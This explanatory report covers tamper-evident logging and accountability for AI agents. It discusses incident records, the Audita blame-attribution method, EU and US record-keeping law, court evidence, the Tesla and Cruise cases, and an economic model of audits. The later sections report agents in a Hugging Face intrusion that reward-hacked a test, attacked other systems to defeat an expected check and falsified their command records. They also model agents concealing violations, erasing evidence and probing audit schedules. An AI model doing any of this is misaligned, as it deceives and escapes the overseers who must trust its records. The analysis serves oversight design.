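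Recent incidents support the point about outside records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* notes that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents four days later. In another incident, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, and the agency responsible for the portal learned of it only on 10 September. By then, a victim that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had none left to compare with OpenAI's account.

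More detailed guidance may follow, since NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updates to its incident-response guidelines and work on collecting evidence among its next steps.

### Tracing harm through several agents

Even a verified log may leave it unclear which of several agents caused a loss. Audita, the system in which every message between agents cites the messages it acts on, is Du and Chen's attempt to calculate the answer. It works as follows:

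1. Each agent signs its messages and states the effect that each one should have.
2. After an incident, Audita sorts the messages into certified, suspect and missing. Only certified messages count as evidence against anyone.
3. The investigator defines the harmful outcome, such as "the shop refunded more than the order total", and Audita follows the citations back from it.
4. Audita drops any message whose effect never reached the outcome.
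5. It works out which of the remaining messages made a difference, and reruns the incident without them to confirm this.
6. It compares each agent's conduct with the duties registered for that agent.

Step 5 gives each agent a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1:

```
responsibility = 1 / (messages changed + messages held fixed)
```

The denominator is the number of messages Audita must change together to prevent the outcome, plus any others it must keep unchanged to show the effect. If changing one message is enough, the agent that wrote it gets 1. If two agents each ordered the refund and either order would have been enough, Audita must remove both, so each agent gets ½. The degrees need not add up to 1, because they are not shares of the blame.

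Suppose the reception agent passes on a proper request, the refund agent raises the amount to $4,000, and a checking agent that should stop excessive refunds does nothing.

| Agent | What would have prevented the loss | Responsibility | Broke a duty? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reception agent | Not passing on the request | 1 | No | Involved but not at fault |
| Refund agent | Not sending the $4,000 request | 1 | Yes | At fault |
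| Checking agent | Sending the order to stop | 1 | Yes | At fault |

A method that identifies only one responsible agent would probably pick the refund agent and miss the checking agent. Du and Chen planted faults in the work of a team of agents solving school mathematics problems. In 138 of the 145 resulting failures, a solver and the agent that combined the solvers' answers were jointly responsible.

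Each method's error is the average distance between the degrees of responsibility it assigned and the correct ones. The error was 0.589 for a language model acting as judge, 0.223 for the best existing method, and 0.159 for a version of Audita that is not given the correct answers to the problems. The comparison gives Audita an advantage, because the "correct" degrees come from the same theory of causes and duties that it uses. With the smallest model tested, the best existing method had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

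In simulated robot accidents modelled on 42 real ones, Audita blamed no one in the 300 cases that were nobody's fault. The language-model judges named a culprit in every run, although the prompt allowed the answer "NONE". A shop that asks a chatbot to read its log and say which agent was to blame will probably be given a name even when no agent was at fault.

Forged messages did not change Audita's findings, because they failed the signature check. An insider with a valid key is harder to deal with, because they can arrange for an innocent agent's message to trigger the harm. Du and Chen prove that Audita will then report the innocent agent as involved but never as at fault, provided that the agent fulfilled its duties.

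The proofs and exact results depend on three assumptions:

- Investigators can rerun the whole system exactly, with the same weights and settings. A shop that rents its model usually cannot, and would have to rely on repeated runs and statistics.
- Agents influence one another only through recorded messages.
- Nobody has stolen a signing key.

The accuracy of the citations also depends on the agents that write them, and a language model may not correctly identify which message influenced it. Audita cannot find fault with an agent that follows all its rules and makes an honest mistake. Du and Chen prove that where honest mistakes are possible, no test based on the records alone can both clear every agent that kept its duties and catch every harmful error.

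The findings also depend heavily on who writes the duties. When Du and Chen changed only the registered duties, the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of cases. The shop should therefore register its agents' duties and commit them to an outsider before anything goes wrong, when nobody knows whom a given wording would help.

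## Legal duties, evidence in court and who keeps the records

The shop chooses which duties to register for its agents, but laws determine which records it must keep and what happens if it falsifies them. Most of these laws require an operator to have records, though few require records that would reveal the operator's own changes.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has logging rules for *high-risk* systems. These include AI in certain regulated products (listed in Annex I) and AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, policing and credit scoring (Annex III). The refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that judged whether customers could afford to pay in instalments probably would be.

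According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* explains that the log must help identify risks and "substantial modifications", and support monitoring by the provider (the company that supplies the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it). A substantial modification is, roughly, a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Some changes to the operational identity should therefore appear in the log, but Article 12 does not require a record of every edited prompt or of who approved it. It prescribes exact fields only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces.

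Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep whichever of these logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. A customer who sues after a year may therefore find that the shop has lawfully deleted the log. Article 21 also requires providers to give the authorities access to the logs they control in response to a reasoned request.

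None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, Cooley notes. Article 12 will now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to the products in Annex I from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 19, 21 and 26.

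None of these articles requires logs to be tamper-evident. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, but a provider that edits its own log is not an outsider. A text file the provider can rewrite at will would seem to satisfy Article 12. The Act does punish some of the dishonesty that such a file makes possible. A company that gives the authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover. After a serious incident, Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation.

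Customers have no general right to read the log, but they may be able to get parts of it under data protection law. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a bank's customer could find out when and why the bank's employees had looked up his data, but it did not give him a general right to the employees' names.

### Write-once storage or an audit trail

US securities brokers have stricter rules. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used to require them to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since the SEC amended the rule in October 2022, a broker may instead use a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail.

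Suppose a broker's AI agent records an order for 100 shares, and an employee later corrects it to 1,000. With write-once storage, the original record stays unchanged and the correction is a new record. With the audit-trail option, the employee can change the record itself, but the system must record who changed it and when, and be able to recreate the original.

| | EU AI Act | SEC Rule 17a-4 |
|---|---|---|
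| Who must keep records | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Securities brokers and dealers |
| Usual minimum period | Six months | Three or six years, depending on the record |
| Protection against later changes | None specified | Write-once storage, or a trail of every change |
| Hash held by an outsider | Not required | Not required |

The audit-trail option works well against an employee who makes changes through the system. It is weaker against an administrator who can edit the trail, since the rule does not require the broker to give anyone a hash of it. A broker that wants to be able to prove its honesty should anchor the trail anyway.

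US public companies are also subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify the company's accounts. According to tianpan.co (2026), the Act requires documented approval for every new model version or system prompt in an agent that materially affects those accounts. This is an interpretation, since the Act mentions neither models nor prompts. Still, an executive who certified the accounts would find it hard to explain an unrecorded prompt change.

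### Standards still in draft

Technical standards could supply the detail that the AI Act leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, is the closest to completion. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the standard as covering common capabilities, requirements and an information model, for use with a risk management system. A European companion, EN 18229-1, applies more directly to Article 12. According to VDE, a German engineering association, its topics include how to choose events through risk management and which events deployers need for monitoring.

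Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that the European one, EN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of the international standard. Until a standard is published, a supplier that advertises compliance with it is referring to a draft. If the EU formally recognises EN 18229-1, a company that follows it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

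The IETF's work on agents is at an earlier stage. Its draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) proposes that each participant in a transaction write its own audit records and pass on enough context for others to link them. Attestation and an independent third-party log are an optional further layer, so an operator could follow the architecture and still keep every record itself. Like the drafts by Sharif and by Kasselman and colleagues, it is not binding, and internet drafts expire after six months unless renewed.

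NIST's plan to revise its log-management guidance, SP 800-92, is also tentative. MeriTalk reports that NIST will study how logging should change for AI, and that this could lead to an update or to additional material on model life cycles, provenance and forensic evidence. NIST has set no deadline. The practices it published with the NSA and CISA in October 2026 are voluntary.

Customers may demand tamper evidence before legislators do. Brian Kuan, who wrote a free hash-chaining recorder for agents, told Help Net Security (*Halo-record*, 2026) that the private standard AIUC-1 now requires tamper-evident logging and that insurers are starting to ask about it. Kuan plans to fund his work by selling a witness service, so he has an interest in that demand. A company that promises such a log in a contract is bound by the promise even if no statute requires the log.

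### How a court weighs a log

Suppose the shop sues its duty manager for the lost $4,000. It offers the log entry that records the manager's approval, but the manager denies approving anything. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the court would have to consider several separate issues.

The shop must first show that the entry is *authentic*, meaning only that it is what the shop says it is. Since 2017, Rule 902(14) has allowed a qualified person to certify in writing that a digital copy matches the original, usually by comparing hashes, so the shop doesn't need to bring a technician to court. The committee that drafted the rule noted that the certificate establishes only authenticity, so the manager can still argue that the entry is unreliable.

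A matching hash shows that the copy in court is identical to the file on the shop's server, but not when that file was last changed. If the shop's auditor received a root on the night of the refund, the shop can prove that nobody has changed the entry since. It still has to account for the hours before that and for who could write to the log during them, which is the question of *custody*. US courts usually let jurors see a record despite a gap in its custody and decide how much the gap matters.

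The manager may object that the log is incomplete. If the shop presents only the approval, Rule 106 lets the manager insist on any other part, such as the prompt's wording, that the jury should in fairness consider with it. If electronic records that the shop should have kept for the case are lost because it failed to take reasonable care of them, Rule 37(e) of the rules of civil procedure lets a judge order measures to repair the harm. But the judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the shop only after finding that the shop meant to deprive the manager of them. An auditor's distinction between "tampered" and "incomplete" can therefore affect who wins. Once the shop expects a lawsuit, it should suspend routine deletion.

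The jury still has to decide whether the entry is true. The entry reports what a person did, so the shop would probably have to overcome the rule against hearsay, which restricts the use of out-of-court statements to prove what they assert. The rule has an exception for records that a business routinely makes at the time of the event, unless the circumstances suggest that they are untrustworthy. The manager would not need the exception to use the shop's log against the shop, because a party's own statements are admissible against it. Dai and colleagues are therefore using an analogy when they call an agent's self-written records "hearsay", and a court might well admit them.

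Many US courts hold that purely automatic output, such as a machine's timestamp, is not hearsay because no person made a statement. The timestamp can still be wrong. To convince the jury that the manager approved the refund, the shop needs other evidence, such as a signature made with a key that only the manager held, or a login record from a system that the agent could not reach.

Under EU law, if an approved provider issues a "qualified" timestamp, courts presume that its time is correct and that the data has not changed since. Anyone who disagrees has to prove otherwise. The presumption does not cover whether the data was true when it was timestamped, so a record of a false approval can still carry a valid qualified timestamp.

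A new EU directive on defective products also makes it risky to withhold records. It applies to products, including software, that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If an injured person has a plausible case and the manufacturer fails to obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume the product was defective. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, so it would not help the shop recover its $4,000.

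### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to the parked car. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. Within minutes, the Model S sent a file of crash data to Tesla's servers and marked its own copy for deletion.

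Angulo and the Benavides family sued in federal court in Miami and asked for the data. Tesla said it did not have the file. Years after the crash, an expert for the plaintiffs recovered data from the car's computer showing that the upload had happened, and Tesla then found the file on its servers. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding evidence. Tesla's lawyers conceded that the company had handled the matter clumsily but denied that it had meant to hide anything.

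In August 2025, the jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash. It set Tesla's share of the compensation at about $43 million and added $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict, which Tesla contested, does not show how much the dispute over the data influenced the jurors.

The plaintiffs could not show that a record existed. A hash chain on Tesla's servers would not have helped, because the plaintiffs could not see the servers. The evidence that helped them was in the wrecked car, which Tesla did not have. If the car had automatically sent its owner a receipt with the file's hash and the time of upload, the plaintiffs could have asked for that exact file at the start and confirmed that the one they received was the one the car had sent.

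### Cruise's false report

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that operated driverless taxis, knew facts about a crash that it left out of its report. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, did not mention the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about it before the company met officials the next day. In November 2024, federal prosecutors in San Francisco announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge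 after three years if the company kept to the terms. The road safety agency had already imposed a penalty of $1.5 million.

The charge came from a section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that makes it a crime to falsify, alter or destroy any record, not just company accounts, to obstruct a federal investigation. Individuals can be imprisoned for up to 20 years. An operator that rewrites its agent's log after learning of such an investigation could face the same charge.

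The taxi's cameras and sensors had recorded the dragging. Tamper-evident storage would have protected those recordings, but it would not have made the report more truthful. Regulators therefore need a way to trace a company's summary to the underlying records. An incident report could include the log's root and the numbers of the relevant entries, so that the agency could request those entries and check them against the root.

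### Four possible custodians

Both cases raise the question of who should hold the records. The ratings in this table are rough judgements, based on the assumption that the custodian holds readable copies.

| Custodian | Independence from the operator | Cost | Confidentiality | Risk of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | None | Lowest | Best for the operator's secrets | Depends on its own security |
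| Customer | Good, though customers have interests of their own | Moderate, and each customer has to pay it | Good for the customer's own records, poor for anyone else's | Many small copies, some badly protected |
| Independent third party | Good, unless it depends on the operator's fees | Moderate | The third party could read everything | High, because it stores many clients' records |
| Regulator | Usually the best | High, and partly public | Officials could read everything, and disclosure laws may apply | High, because it stores a whole industry's records |

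Having the operator keep the records costs least, but the operator also has the most to hide. Kuan told Help Net Security that asking prospective customers to trust a vendor's own logs "breaks the oldest rule in assurance." He recommends an outside witness, since one run by the operator would not reassure anyone else.

Customers have reasons to alter records, so they should receive signed copies. A customer usually sees only part of what an agent does, and may lose the copy before needing it. Victims who were never customers have no copy. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the agents took about 17,600 actions in five days, and Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the agents' logs, according to Kuan.

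An independent custodian avoids many of these problems, but the operator usually chooses and pays it. If the contract lets the operator dismiss the custodian during a dispute, the operator can use that power to pressure it. The operator also remains responsible for its records when someone else stores them. TinyFish points out that US securities brokers keep their legal duties even when an outside vendor holds their records.

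Operators can't easily influence regulators, but regulators are poor places to keep large amounts of sensitive data. In 2017 the SEC disclosed that intruders had got into its system for company filings. Companies also have legitimate secrets, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) weighs the need to protect them against the benefits of independent assessment.

The shop can split custody among several parties. It could keep the readable records itself and deposit an encrypted copy with an independent company that has no key. The auditor and the bank would hold the roots, and an escrow agent would hold a spare key, which it would release on a court order or with both sides' consent. A breach at the storage company would expose only encrypted data. A regulator could hold just the roots, with a legal right to demand the rest.

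Storage would cost little. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes per event, so an agent that produces one event a second would fill about 16 GB a year, although long documents would add to this. Most of the expense would be paying people to manage the keys, answer requests and test that the copies are usable.

### More audits or better records

An operator with a limited budget must divide it between checking records and protecting them. Gans and Holden (2026) give an economic model of this choice in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* In their model, an agent can do its task in an authorised or an unauthorised way, and if it breaks the rules, it also decides how much effort to put into hiding this. The *provider*, here the company that trains the agent, commits to a random audit and sets the size of the penalty through the objective it trains the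 agent to pursue. The agent understands the odds and chooses whatever gives it the highest expected reward.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Some agents would gain 10 points of reward by breaking a rule, and others would gain 30. The penalty for getting caught is 100 points. An audit exposes 80% of open violations. An agent can spend 15 points on concealment, after which an audit exposes only 20%. The expected rewards from a violation, compared with obeying, are

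```
open:    gain - (audit rate × 0.8 × 100)
hidden:  gain - 15 - (audit rate × 0.2 × 100)
```

An agent obeys if neither result is above zero.

| Audit rate | Agents that would gain 10 | Agents that would gain 30 | Chance of catching a violation by the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Violate openly | Violate openly | 8% |
| 30% | Obey | Violate and hide it | 6% |
| 50% | Obey | Violate and hide it | 10% |
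| 80% | Obey | Obey | No violations |

Tripling the audit rate from 10% to 30% deters the first group. It also leads the second group to hide its violations, so the chance of catching one falls from 8% to 6%. Gans and Holden prove that this can happen in general. An operator that judged its audits by the share of violators caught might conclude that tripling them had been a mistake, even though, if the groups were equal in size, it had stopped violations by half the agents. An operator that counted only the violations it found would instead overestimate its success.

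In this example, the second group obeys once the audit rate reaches 75%. If the operator pays for a recorder that the agent can't access, and an audit then exposes 60% of hidden violations instead of 20%, the necessary rate falls to 37.5%. For a company that handles 1,000 refunds a week and spends $5 on each audit, this cuts the weekly audit bill from $3,750 to $1,875. The recorder is worth buying if it costs less than the $1,875 saved each week.

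A larger penalty can reduce the cost further. If the provider raises it from 100 points to 1,000, an audit rate of 7.5% is enough even without the new recorder. Gans and Holden show that rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agent cannot find out in advance whether it will be audited, and the penalty can exceed the reward for the task.

More audits and larger penalties won't deter an agent that can erase the evidence for fewer points than it gains from the violation. Suppose an agent can spend 20 points to destroy every trace of a violation that gains it 30. It keeps 10 points, whatever the audit rate or the penalty. The provider then has to make erasure harder or the violation less attractive. For instance, it could give the agent 12 points for stopping and reporting that it can't complete the task. The violation would then gain the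 agent only 18 points more than reporting, which is less than the 20 it would spend on erasure.

Secrecy about the selection matters for a similar reason. If the agent can give up 5 points to learn whether it will be audited, it can break the rule only when it won't be. If breaking the rule gains it 30 points, this strategy is worthwhile unless the operator audits at least 83% of the time, however large the penalty. The operator can prevent this by choosing which actions to audit after the agent has acted.

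Gans and Holden apply the model to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's agents were supposed to exploit particular weaknesses in a test and submit the answers. Many had already obtained the answers by unauthorised means, but they expected a check on how they had done so. They kept attacking other systems to learn how the check worked and defeat it, and some developed ways to make the record of their commands show different actions. Expecting an audit had therefore led the agents to do more harm to others, even though OpenAI's grader performed no such check.

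The evidence of the main violation survived these attempts, so Gans and Holden blame two other conditions. First, the agents expected to lose at most their credit for the task, and most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Stopping would have earned them no credit, so they had none to lose by cheating. Second, the grader was fixed in advance, which made it worth learning about.

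Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* points out that the model is a theoretical prediction and that the paper does not test the proposed controls in a working company. The model's numbers depend on how much of a burden concealment is for an agent, and that burden may be very small if the agent uses its operator's computers to do it. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a formal penalty may not change what an agent prefers to do.

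The model implies that the shop should spend on durable records first. The shop rents its AI model and cannot write penalties into the training, so it cannot rely on rare audits with severe consequences. It can put the recorder out of the agent's reach, send roots to its auditor and match the log against the bank's ledger. It still needs to audit some refunds, chosen at random after the agent has made them, because durable evidence is a deterrent only if someone examines it. The same reasoning applies to the shop's log administrator, who, unlike the agent, can be fired.
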